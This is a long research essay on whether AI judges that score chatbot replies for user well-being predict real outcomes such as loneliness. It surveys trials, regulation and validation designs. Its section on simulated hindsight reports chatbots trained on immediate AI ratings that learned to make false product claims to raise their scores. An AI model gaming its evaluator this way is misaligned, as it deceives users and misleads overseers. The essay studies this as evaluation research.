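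That is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as ImpactBench and VERA-MH, which rely on simulated users. Therapy researchers have had more success with role-play. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites evidence that sessions with people trained to play patients are comparable to real ones for rating adherence. But adherence concerns what the therapist does, while Bean and co-authors were measuring what users do, which includes leaving out a key symptom or overlooking the right answer in a long reply. Simulated users may be adequate for checking whether a chatbot suggests calling a friend, but misleading about whether real users follow the suggestion.

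### Higher practice grades, lower exam grades

Teaching offers the clearest case of a good early result followed by a bad later one. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. The trial covered about fifty classrooms, each with four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practiced with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had prompts designed to protect learning, and the rest had no AI.

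During practice, grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than without AI. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI, while GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented the loss. Students had used GPT Base to get through the problems without learning to solve them. FutureEd reports that a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking.

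Practice grades only partly predicted what students learned. Students who used GPT Tutor got better practice grades than those who used GPT Base, and they also learned more. But students who used GPT Base got better practice grades than those who had no AI, yet learned less. GPT Tutor also raised practice grades greatly without raising exam grades. These results illustrate Prentice's point that a surrogate can be valid for one comparison and not for another. A developer could have used practice grades to choose between the two chatbots, but a school that used them to decide whether to provide GPT Base would have harmed its students.

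A judge with the right rubric could have avoided the mistake. A rubric that rewarded correct, complete solutions would have given GPT Base a high score, but an experienced teacher would probably have penalized giving the answer away, having watched many students copy answers and then fail exams. Far fewer people have watched what happens to someone who lets a chatbot write every difficult message to a partner. A judge may well be right that the chatbot's message is better than the user's own. But any decline in the user's ability to handle such conversations would show only when the chatbot isn't there, just as the harm in Turkey showed only in the exam.

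### How far the successes carry over

Ewbank and colleagues had several advantages that a general chatbot's developer lacks. Their patients had all come for help with a mental health disorder and were receiving treatments approved for it. The questionnaires measured the symptoms that the treatment was meant to reduce, so every session was about the outcome being measured. Users of a general chatbot have no problem in common, and most of their conversations are about everyday tasks such as making spreadsheets, writing essays and planning dinner.

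This weakens any link between scores and well-being. Suppose that only 5 of a user's 100 conversations affect their well-being, and that the average score of those five has the same correlation with well-being as CBT techniques had with improvement, 0.06. If the judge averages all 100 scores, and the scores vary independently, the correlation falls to

0.06 × √(5/100) = 0.013

A researcher would need about 2,200 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the first correlation, and more than 40,000 to detect the second. Scoring only conversations about personal matters could reduce these numbers, but it would leave out some relevant conversations, such as those about dinner, if the Stanford-led team is right that AI makes people lonelier by replacing small requests to family and colleagues.

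## Why judges are seldom tested against later outcomes

Most university researchers could not run a study of 40,000 chatbot users. The largest developers have many times that number of users and could score every conversation, but they mostly check their welfare judges against human raters who read the same text. Some obstacles to checking the judges against later outcomes would slow down any developer, while others would disappear if a developer wanted the answer.

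### Transcripts without outcomes

Phang and colleagues explain why OpenAI could not answer all its questions from ordinary ChatGPT use. The platform did not collect much of the information they wanted to adjust for, such as users' gender and earlier experience with AI. Few users fill in surveys, and those who do may not be typical. OpenAI also could not control which version of the chatbot people used or what they talked about.

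A platform's owner can collect conversations at no extra cost. That helps explain why OpenAI ran its classifiers on more than three million conversations, while only 981 people, who were each paid $100, completed the trial. A developer with a new rubric can apply it to stored conversations within hours, but has to contact people again to learn anything new about their lives.

Outside researchers can give a depression questionnaire to anyone who agrees to answer it, but they rely on users to donate their chat histories, and they cannot assign people to versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has not released. The MIT team could test specially configured voice modes because OpenAI supplied them. Kirk and co-authors did not need a developer's help because they steered a model that anyone can download, but few people use that model in daily life.

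### Models that change before results arrive

Well-being usually changes slowly. Phang and colleagues warn that even 28 days may be too short to measure a meaningful change, and the Character.AI follow-up took a year. Developers update their models faster than that. OpenAI deployed its mental health update on 3 October 2025 and compared it with a version from that August. A three-month trial of the August version, started on the day it came out, would still have been running when OpenAI replaced it.

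The judge can change too. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that companies may update or retire their models without notice, so a researcher may not be able to rerun the judge that produced the original scores. According to the MIT Media Lab, system prompts, memory and safeguards can also change how a chatbot behaves, so a result for a model may not hold for the product people use.

Rapid updates are less of an obstacle than they seem. A developer can keep an old version running for the volunteers in a trial. It also needs to know only whether variants the judge scores higher tend to leave people better off, not how every version affected its users. A finding based on many variants could apply to the next one if the next one differs from them in familiar ways.

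### Consent and privacy

OpenAI's remaining reason is ethical. Phang and colleagues believe users should be told about any experiment on emotional well-being and should choose whether to join, particularly if the researchers are looking for psychological harm. This rule is sensible, but it limits a study to people who are willing to take part.

The rule also fits poorly with how companies develop products. They commonly run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions and compare results such as time spent. These users may become more or less lonely whether or not anyone measures it. If a company needs consent only to ask about loneliness, it can change people's chatbots without consent as long as it doesn't find out how they fared. Consent still matters, because questions about depression are intrusive and some experiments would deliberately include a version that researchers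 expect to do harm. But the main risk in an ordinary A/B test comes from the chatbot, and a voluntary questionnaire adds little to it.

Privacy protections limit what researchers can do with the data. OpenAI kept only the classifiers' labels from its study of ordinary users, so researchers cannot apply a new rubric to the study's records. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes a similar conflict in California, where companies may need to analyze and retain sensitive mental health information to detect suicide risk. Linking whole conversations to depression scores or medical records would create an even more sensitive data set.

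Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that long-term measurement is too noisy and too risky for privacy. They accept that follow-ups can be biased and that collecting them at scale could encourage surveillance. But they reply that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, which may affect people's lives without anyone auditing the effects. They propose follow-ups that users opt into and that collect as little information as possible.

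Existing studies suggest this is feasible. An ethics board approved the OpenAI and MIT trial, and participants explicitly agreed to have their individual data analyzed. In the later study of ChatGPT histories, 766 people donated their conversations and answered a depression questionnaire. Privacy rules and ethics boards make these studies slower and less representative, but don't prevent them.

### One outcome for hundreds of replies

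A judge can score every reply, while a questionnaire might give one result a month. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, meaning that it is hard to tell which of many earlier actions contributed to a late result. Suppose a user receives 300 replies in a month and is less lonely at the end. A training method that has only the final loneliness score must give all 300 replies the same credit, including any that made the user lonelier.

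The numbers quickly become unmanageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between two model variants, a trial needs about 12,500 people. If the benefit comes equally from 300 replies, each contributes 0.05/300, or about 0.00017 SD. The required sample grows with the square of 300, so detecting the effect of improving a single reply would take

12,500 × 300² ≈ 1.1 billion people

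Training therefore tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. Anderson and colleagues describe several ways to supply a better one. The least demanding is to score each reply for behavior that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty instead of settling it too soon. Many welfare judges already do something like this, but Anderson and colleagues say that researchers still need to validate such scores against outcomes that matter. The most demanding is to compare whole conversations by how they turned out, for instance preferring those that led to less regret.

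A model that forecasts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation falls between these in cost. The reward for each reply is the change in the forecast, a technique called potential-based shaping. Suppose the forecast of a user's later well-being, on a ten-point scale, starts at 6.0 and is 6.2, 6.1 and 6.5 after each of three replies. The rewards are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.4. If the user later reports a well-being of 6.3, a final correction of −0.2 brings the total to +0.3, which is the reported outcome minus the first forecast. The intermediate forecasts speed up learning, and because they cancel out of the total, they don't change which conversations count as best. But someone still has to decide which outcome matters and collect enough examples of it to train the forecasting model.

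The difficulty of telling which replies affected a user's later outcome is a good reason to train a chatbot on a judge's scores, but it doesn't justify leaving the judge untested. A validation study doesn't need to identify which reply helped, because it can compare average outcomes between versions of the chatbot, using one result per person.

### What researchers are expected to report

Researchers also have little reason to collect outcomes if reviewers and readers accept studies without them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 published benchmarks for language models, found that only about half of the papers discussed whether their benchmark was valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, reports that 16% of those benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is indirect evidence about welfare judges, since the review covered papers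 from 2018 to 2024 and may have missed benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, if most papers don't check whether a difference could be due to chance, few researchers are likely to follow people for months to collect outcomes.

Better statistics alone would not show whether a judge's verdicts predict how users fare. MIT Media Lab cites the 16% figure as a problem that its own benchmark, ImpactBench, should avoid. Its team had the judge score the same conversations three times, and all three scores agreed in 82.5% of cases. They also resampled the results 10,000 times to estimate their uncertainty. These checks measure how stable the scores are, but the team still calls its criteria "behavioral proxies", and a chatbot can pass a test of supporting people's independence even if its users become no more independent.

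Chehbouni and colleagues' proposal for documenting AI judges would improve reporting considerably. Its 45 questions cover matters such as the choice of criteria, the exact prompt and the harm that wrong scores could cause. Two are about whether the developer has tested the judge or its scores for validity, but a developer could answer both with a figure for agreement with experts. None of the 45 is specifically about what later happened to the people whose conversations the judge scored.

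This omission is understandable, because Chehbouni and colleagues based the questions on three uses of AI judges: summarizing text, training models to be safe and labeling data. For a summary, a careful reader's opinion may be most of what a developer needs. Even the test they describe of a judge's practical value relies on human ratings. Researchers trained a model on an AI judge's feedback, then asked people to assess the model's answers. Chehbouni and colleagues also warn that researchers often treat a judge as validated because an earlier study tested it on a different task. A developer could easily make this mistake by using a judge that works well for summaries to score advice about a breakup.

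### Whether companies want the answer

A company might prefer not to test its judge against later outcomes if it expects the variant the judge rates highest to reduce usage. For example, a study could find that this variant leaves people less lonely but also leads them to chat for 20 minutes less each day. Anderson and colleagues argue that business incentives work against such a variant, because usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued use even when less would be better for the user. These incentives are not evidence that any company has avoided or buried such research.

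Some of OpenAI's conduct is evidence to the contrary. It published the finding that the heaviest users in its trial with MIT became more dependent and socialized less. It also supported a California law that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". But limiting minors' use costs a company much less than limiting everyone's.

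In the rules they have written for their models, Anthropic and OpenAI also oppose using engagement as the goal. But these rules describe how a chatbot should behave and do not commit either company to measuring whether people become too reliant on it, or to releasing a variant that people use less. Outsiders see only the studies that companies choose to publish, so they cannot tell how often commercial interests have affected these decisions.

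### What laws and regulators require

A legal duty to measure outcomes could override these incentives, but California's laws on companion chatbots mostly cover procedures. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain any other information, including personal information about users.

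A count of referrals is weak evidence of how users fared. If a company reports 10,000 referrals one year and 15,000 the next, more of its users may have been in danger, or its software may have got better at detecting it. The law does require "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which comes closer to measuring an outcome, but it does not specify the methods or require companies to check on anyone after a conversation.

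The law OpenAI supported, Senate Bill 1119, is called Adam's Law, for a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. Starting in July 2027, companies must assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the official summary published by CalMatters (2026). The assessment must summarize the results of "any evaluation" of each harm the law covers. In a version that a California State Assembly committee considered, those harms included severe psychological or emotional harm to a child.

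That wording could cover a study of how children fare over several months, but apparently also a judge's scores for simulated conversations, which are much quicker to produce. Companies must complete the assessment before release, so they have no data on ordinary use of the new version, although they could test it on volunteers or draw on experience with earlier versions.

Legislators also removed some stronger provisions from the bill. An earlier version required companies to assess every year how likely each harm was among children, and required the state's attorney general to publish an annual report on the companies' audits. Under the final law, independent auditors check whether companies have followed their policies. The attorney general can request an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

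In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a broader inquiry into how seven companies measure, test and monitor their chatbots' possible harm to children and teenagers. *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) requires each company to submit any research linking a product to harm or to how much people use it, including A/B tests and outside studies the company has obtained. If a company has compared a judge's scores with users' later well-being and found signs of harm, the FTC should receive the results. The public may not see them, because the FTC reports confidential information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

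The order covers information companies already have and does not require new studies. Its examples of ways to detect harm are automated review, human review and complaints, none of which requires following users over time. Such orders could discourage research, because companies must hand over any evidence of harm they find and can avoid this by not looking.

### What a developer could change

OpenAI has already followed users over time, when it labeled the conversations of heavy voice-mode users for three months. But it ran its survey only once and asked mainly how people saw and used ChatGPT. If it had given volunteers a loneliness questionnaire at the start and end, it could have tested whether the labels predicted a change in loneliness.

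Cost isn't a serious obstacle for a large developer either. The comparison that needs 12,500 people would need only about 2,900 if starting loneliness predicted final loneliness as well as it seemed to in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Paying them $100 each would cost about $290,000. Testing a judge properly would take many such comparisons, but even 20 would cost about $6 million in participant payments, plus staff and computing. Few universities could afford that, and they would still need a developer to provide the variants.

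A developer has much less control over who agrees to take part and how long harm takes to appear. Someone who hides their chatbot use from their family may not want to share the conversations with researchers, however well the study protects privacy. And if a chatbot gradually weakens people's friendships over two years, a two-month study cannot measure the full effect, no matter how many people volunteer.

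## How a validation study could be designed

Suppose a developer's AI judge prefers replies that point lonely users towards other people. A randomized trial could test whether such replies leave people less lonely. Each volunteer would use one randomly assigned version of a chatbot for eight weeks and answer questionnaires before, during and after, with a last one at six months. A university could run the same trial on a model that anyone can download, as Kirk and colleagues did.

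### Fixing the judge and its predictions

The developer first freezes the judge so that nobody can adjust it once results arrive. Wang and colleagues count the rating scale and the settings that control a model's randomness as parts of a judge, so the frozen copy should include these as well as the model, prompt, rubric and cutoff. Companies retire their models, so a judge that researchers can download and store is safer than one available only through a company's service.

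Scores from one model given one prompt are noisy. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on rating how appropriately language learners phrase things, measures reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the texts. When three models scored each response under four prompts, their average had a reliability of 0.93. The figure rose to 0.98 when those three models were treated as the only judges of interest, rather than as a sample of possible judges. The second calculation suits a trial with a frozen judge, but the trial's result then applies only to that judge.

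Next, the developer records predictions based on the judge's scores in a public registry before the trial starts. Each prediction has to be specific enough for the trial to prove it wrong, which "higher scores are better" is not. For example, the developer could predict that people whose chatbot scores four points higher will be 0.05 standard deviations less lonely after eight weeks.

The registry should also hold forecasts from simpler measures, such as minutes of use, length of replies and loneliness after one week. Loneliness after one week will be the hardest for the judge to outperform. The platform experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together found that an early measurement of the outcome itself is often hard to beat. If a questionnaire in week one forecasts loneliness in week eight as well as the judge does, the developer could use the questionnaire instead.

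### Choosing outcomes and follow-up times

The trial should have one main outcome, the UCLA-8 loneliness score at eight weeks. With six independent outcomes, each tested at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%. Correcting for that would require about 54% more participants. The other questionnaires can be secondary outcomes. They still matter because a chatbot might make people less lonely by making them dependent on it.

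Anderson and colleagues recommend combining general scales, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, with questions about the decision or behavior being studied. For example, researchers could ask someone who had been through a breakup whether they contacted a friend and whether they regret anything the chatbot encouraged them to do.

A welfare trial should report the average change along with the shares of people who got meaningfully better and meaningfully worse. An average change of zero could mean that nobody changed or that some people's gains offset others' losses. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, guidance on wellness chatbots from a health-industry coalition, warns against using an effect size on its own and calls for the share of people who improved meaningfully. Clinical trials often count a patient as responding if their symptom score falls by at least half.

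Participants would answer the loneliness questionnaire at the start, after one, four and eight weeks, and at six months. By six months they would have gone back to using whichever chatbots they like, so the last survey would test whether a difference lasts but couldn't show the effect of six months of exposure. A separate survey team should send the questionnaires outside the chat, so that participants don't have to tell a friendly chatbot that it hasn't helped them.

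### Assigning people to chatbots

The developer can make two chatbots from the same model, since chatbots that differ in training would differ in many ways that don't affect the judge's scores. For each message, the model writes eight candidate replies and the judge scores them. One group of users always receives the highest-scored reply and the other always receives the lowest. The groups then differ only in how the judge scored their replies, so comparing how they fare tests the judge's scores directly.

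If the scores of candidate replies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of eight will average about 4.3 points above the worst. Giving the second group a random reply instead of the worst would be kinder, but it would halve both this gap and the expected difference in loneliness, so detecting that difference would take four times as many people. The developer could defend using the lowest-scored replies by arguing that its ordinary chatbot might have given any of them, although ordinary users wouldn't get the worst candidate every time. The developer should tell volunteers before they agree to take part that they may be given the lowest-scored replies throughout.

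A third group would go without AI, following the model of *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. The judge would have no transcripts to score for this group, but comparing it with the other two would show whether even the best-scored chatbot leaves people better off than no chatbot. The two chatbot groups could also give up AI for one day, as that trial's control group did, so that all participants have agreed to give up AI for some period.

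Many people will refuse to stop using AI. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users the Stanford-led team screened, 2,895 were willing to stop for $40 a week. The developer should therefore ask people whether they are willing before assigning them to groups, and compare the group without AI only with people in the chatbot groups who were also willing. Some people who agree to stop will break the ban. Among those who finished the two-week ban, 81% kept to it fully, and eight weeks would be harder. The main analysis should still compare people by the group they were assigned to, because those who keep to a ban may differ from those who break it. If the ban made people 0.05 SD less lonely but only 81% kept to it, and the rest gained nothing, the measured difference would be about 0.04 SD.

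### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

where d is the difference in SD and r is the correlation between starting and final scores. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% standard for significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.05 SD, each group needs about 6,280 people if the analysis ignores starting scores. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8 and the analysis adjusts for this, 2,260 are enough.

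For about 2,260 people per group to finish the study, the developer would have to recruit about 2,540 per group at the 89% completion rate in Kirk and colleagues' trial, or about 5,800 at the 39% rate in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and allowed one missed session a week.

Dropout can also create a false result. Suppose 10% of each group are 1 SD lonelier than everyone else, neither chatbot affects anyone, and half of the lonelier people in one group quit because they dislike their chatbot's replies. If the team surveys only those who remain, average loneliness will be 0.10 SD above the majority's level in the group that kept everyone and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 SD above it in the other. The second group's chatbot will appear to have reduced loneliness by 0.047 SD, almost exactly the effect the trial is designed to detect.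 The team should therefore keep sending questionnaires, and paying for answers, after people stop chatting.

The group without AI can be smaller if the expected difference is larger. The deactivation trial found a difference of 0.10 SD, and about 320 people would be enough to detect that against a chatbot group of 2,260. The true difference may be smaller, so a cautious developer would recruit more. The OpenAI and MIT trial paid $100 for half the time. If everyone in this study gets $200 and those who give up AI get another $40 a week, payments come to about $1.2 million with 5,080 people recruited to the chatbot groups and 360 to the group without AI.

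### Scoring without knowledge of the outcomes

The judge should receive the transcripts in random order, without each user's group or questionnaire answers, and the people who run the judge should not have access to the outcomes. The transcripts can still reveal an outcome, for example when a user writes in week seven that they feel much less alone. For forecasts about individuals, the judge should therefore see only the first four weeks of chats, and the analysis should adjust for loneliness at week four.

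Human experts should rate some of the same replies, to check that the judge applies the rubric properly. A random sample would contain few of the lowest-scored replies, which matter most, so the study could oversample them and then weight the results to match the full set. Wang and colleagues used this method to check a judge that had labeled only 2,212 of about 49,000 recommendations irrelevant. They drew 90 of their 300 examples from those 2,212 and hid the judge's labels from the raters.

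### Analyzing replies, users and variants

The comparison between the two chatbot groups tests the combined effect of many of the judge's choices among replies. A single reply's effect on loneliness weeks later is too small to measure, but its effect on what someone does by the next day may be measurable. When participants describe a personal problem, the chatbot could pick at random between a high-scored and a low-scored reply, and researchers could ask them the next day whether they had spoken to anyone about it. Each participant would provide several such comparisons. This would test whether the advice leads to contact, which is one step in the argument for the rubric, but not whether the contact helps.

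For individual users, the analysis relates each person's average score to their later loneliness. Noise in both measures shrinks the correlation:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outcome)

If the true correlation is 0.20 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, the observed correlation would be 0.20 × √0.48 = 0.14, and a study would need about 400 people to detect it. The reliability of 0.6 is lower than in the tutorial on language learners because a user's average score also depends on which conversations they had. A true correlation of 0.20 is a generous assumption. If it were 0.06, as for techniques in online therapy, the observed correlation would be 0.04 and the study would need about 4,500 people, roughly the number who finish in the two chatbot groups. Even then, the study would show only that users who get higher-scored replies fare better, not that the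 replies are the reason, because users affect the scores of the replies they get.

The developer needs many versions of a chatbot to learn whether the judge can rank new ones. If five versions' scores correlate at 0.8 with their users' outcomes, the 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99, so the judge could rank versions almost perfectly or slightly worse than chance. With thirty versions and the same correlation, the interval is 0.62 to 0.90. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.8 means the judge picks the better of two versions about 80% of the time. The intervals correspond to 41% to 95% for five versions and 71% to 86% for thirty.

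These intervals assume that each variant's effect is known exactly. In a trial with thirty groups of 400 people, about the size of Kirk and colleagues' groups, each group's average would have a standard error of 0.03 SD after adjustment for starting scores. If the variants' true effects had a standard deviation of 0.05 SD, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.69. If their standard deviation were only 0.02 SD, it would appear as 0.44. The variants should therefore differ a lot. They should also differ in several ways, such as honesty, warmth and how readily they suggest turning to other people, because a trial that varied only warmth would show only whether the judge is right about warmth.

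It also helps to include variants for which the judge's score and other predictors, such as time spent chatting, lead to different forecasts. One example is a variant that scores well but keeps people chatting for hours. If the best-scored variants were also the least used, researchers couldn't tell whether the score or the time spent chatting predicted how users fared.

Taking scores and outcomes from the same people can also create a misleading correlation between groups. Lonely users may draw higher-scored replies, so a group that happens to contain more of them would have both a higher score and a worse outcome. Even if all thirty variants were identical, the correlation between groups would on average equal the correlation between individuals, and larger groups wouldn't reduce it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy called experiment splitting, in which the analyst randomly divides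 each group in two and takes the scores from one half and the outcomes from the other. The chance makeup of each half then affects only one of the two measures. Scoring every variant on the same test messages would also work, although those messages may not resemble what participants write.

### Results for and against the judge

With 2,260 people in each chatbot group, the difference in loneliness has a 95% interval of about ±0.035 SD. The developer can therefore state in advance how it will interpret each result.

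| Reduction in loneliness with the higher-scored replies | 95% interval | Reading agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 0.015 to 0.085 | Supports the judge |
| 0.02 SD | −0.015 to 0.055 | Undecided; more people needed |
| 0.00 SD | −0.035 to 0.035 | Rules out the predicted benefit |
| −0.05 SD | −0.085 to −0.015 | The judge's preferences do harm |

The developer should require more than a reduction in loneliness. It could also require that the higher-scored group be no more than 0.05 SD worse on emotional dependence or depression, and that the judge's forecasts across variants beat forecasts based on minutes of use. For the thirty-variant trial, a reasonable standard is that the lower end of the interval for the correlation be above 0.5. A correlation above 0.5 means that the judge picks the better of two variants at least two times in three. A company that intends to release variants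 based on the score alone should set a higher standard than one that uses the score to decide which variants to test.

The developer should rule out some excuses in advance. If loneliness is the registered outcome and only life satisfaction changes, the developer can test life satisfaction in a new trial but can't count the original trial as a success. It also can't blame light use afterwards unless it registered a minimum. If participants are supposed to chat for 20 minutes a day but average five, the trial is a weak test, and the developer should state this in the registration, before anyone knows the result.

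### Re-scoring finished trials

Several trials already have what is needed to test a judge, including transcripts, random assignment and questionnaires from before and after. Running a new judge on the transcripts takes little more than computing time. With the 1,820 people who completed Kirk and colleagues' trial, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07 between the judge's scores and well-being. With the 2,190 or so people who have complete records in the trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, the researcher would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06. Both trials are probably too small to detect a correlation of 0.025, the value calculated earlier for a judge that always picks the better of two variants.

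Validating a judge's comparisons between variants is harder still. Kirk and colleagues tested ten variants, with five levels of warmth, each with and without memory. Well-being hardly differed between them, so even a perfect judge would have almost no difference to predict. Separation distress did differ, so a judge whose rubric covers dependence could be tested on that, although the result would be little evidence about a rubric for loneliness.

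Knowledge of the results could also bias re-scoring, because anyone who writes a rubric now may know how these trials turned out, and the papers may be in a recent model's training data. Researchers can reduce this risk by developing the rubric on half of the participants, testing it once on the rest, and using a judge model trained before the results appeared. Re-scoring is most useful for eliminating poor judges before anyone pays for a new trial.

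### Surveys, donated chats and past A/B tests

Opt-in surveys are the cheapest way to collect new outcomes. Anderson and colleagues propose asking users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation, at first only to evaluate chatbots and later, if the answers prove valid, to train them. A developer could add such surveys to A/B tests it already plans to run. If 5% of people respond, getting 2,260 answers per version would take about 45,000 invitations per version, which is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The developer should invite people before assigning them to a version, so that it has a starting score for everyone who joins and the version can't affect who joins. The version can still affect who answers the last survey.

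Data donation suits researchers outside the companies. A few hundred donors who each answered the same questionnaire twice might be enough to detect a strong link between the judge's scores and users' outcomes, though only at the level of individual users.

A company could also pool its past A/B tests. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. The best-documented example of checking early measures this way comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 14 days of data to forecast effects over 63 days in 1,098 test groups, which produced the 95% agreement mentioned earlier. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were inconclusive, and a rule that called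 every test inconclusive would have matched those.

The results for launches are more informative. Of the changes that qualified for launch based on the forecast, 79% also qualified on the full data, and the forecast identified 65% of all the changes that qualified on the full data. None of the changes it identified proved significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing justifies the missed successes, since a company could make up for them by running about 53% more two-week tests. A welfare judge with the same record would be very useful, but its task would be harder because Netflix's forecast used early values of the outcome itself.

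Past tests can also help a company choose between two judges. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 earlier tests to estimate how much its main long-term measure would have risen under different launch rules. Netflix chose tests that resembled those it planned to run, found that a new early measure did better than the old one, and adopted it. A chatbot company could compare an old rubric with a new one in the same way.

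Companies' past tests probably recorded clicks, usage and retention, with few or no answers about loneliness. Pooling them would show whether a judge predicts which chatbots people keep using, and validating judges this way could reward the habits a welfare rubric is supposed to discourage. Long tests are also unrepresentative, because companies usually stop a test early when a change does obvious damage. They therefore know least about the long-term effects of the worst variants. Sigerson and colleagues' experts concluded that no early measure can be validated without at least some long experiments, but that a company learns a great deal from even a few.

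### Simulated hindsight

A quicker method is to have a model simulate what happens after the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots that advised simulated customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In ordinary training, an AI evaluator rated the advice as soon as the customer had made a choice. The ratings rose while the customers' actual results got worse, because the chatbot learned to make false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. In the other version, the evaluator saw how the purchase turned out before rating the advice. Exaggeration then no longer raised the ratings, because it could not change the television's features.

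Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Participants had to find a product that met a requirement. They asked a chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Afterwards, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the service again.

| Training | Rating before learning the result | Rating afterwards | Regret rate |
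|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either chatbot. The experiment is good evidence that judging advice by its results can reverse a verdict. But it measured satisfaction with an imaginary purchase, and only within minutes. The simulator also had a list of each product's features, and there is no similar list for predicting whether a friend will pick up the phone or whether talking to them will help.

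Models are still poor at filling in such facts about particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the people with their copies on 164 new outcomes. The average correlation between a person and their copy was only 0.20. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the copies' accuracy was 0.748, hardly better than the 0.746 for copies built from demographic facts alone. The full copies' average answers were off by about 0.35 standard deviations, so a whole population of them is roughly as informative as ten real people for estimating the average.

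An error that affects two chatbots equally would cancel out when a developer compares them. But Peng and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which such copies reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found systematic errors when models estimated life satisfaction from profiles, especially in poorer countries and those with little online presence.

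Newer simulators cover longer periods. *E2Sim* (2026) tracks people's goals, activities and surroundings over 60 simulated days, so an early action can have effects weeks later. *E2Sim* reports that its method produced more meaningful chains of events and fewer near-repetitions than four simpler methods. Both measures assess how believable a simulation is, but a believable simulation of a breakup can still have a different outcome from the real one.

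A developer should test simulated hindsight as another kind of judge in the same trial. One judge could score each conversation as written, and another could score it after reading a simulation of the user's next month. If the second judge predicted users' actual loneliness better, the simulation would be worth using.

### Vulnerable users and rare harm

The people most at risk are the hardest to include, but if the trial excludes everyone with symptoms of depression, its result won't apply to the people a welfare rubric is most meant to protect. A reasonable compromise is to admit people who score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, with clinicians on call, and to refer anyone in immediate danger to care instead of enrolling them. Any participant who mentions suicide during the trial should get the same carefully tested response, whichever group they are in. The team can store the reply the chatbot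 would otherwise have sent and have the judge score it later.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, which people used only for technical faults. They also sent weekly educational material and explained the study fully at the end. A longer trial that deliberately gives people low-scored replies should add an independent board that sees the outcomes as they arrive and can stop a group early, as happened in the heart drug trial. It should also take care over how people's conversations with the chatbot end, because 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' study felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

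Chehbouni and colleagues recommend breaking a judge's results down by group, and *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a method for finding the groups of users in which an early measure stops predicting the later one. Checking results within groups requires more participants than checking the overall average. If a quarter of participants have symptoms of depression, each chatbot group will contain about 565 of them, enough to detect a difference of 0.10 SD but not 0.05. Recruiting more people with these symptoms would help. The developer should also name the groups to be checked in advance, because a search through dozens will turn up a few in which the judge seems to fail just by chance.

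A trial of this size cannot rule out rare, severe harm. If one person in a thousand became 2 SD lonelier, the average would move by 0.002 SD. If nobody among 2,260 people came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/2,260, or one in 750. Among 100 million users, that would be more than 130,000 people. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect a rise in risk from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

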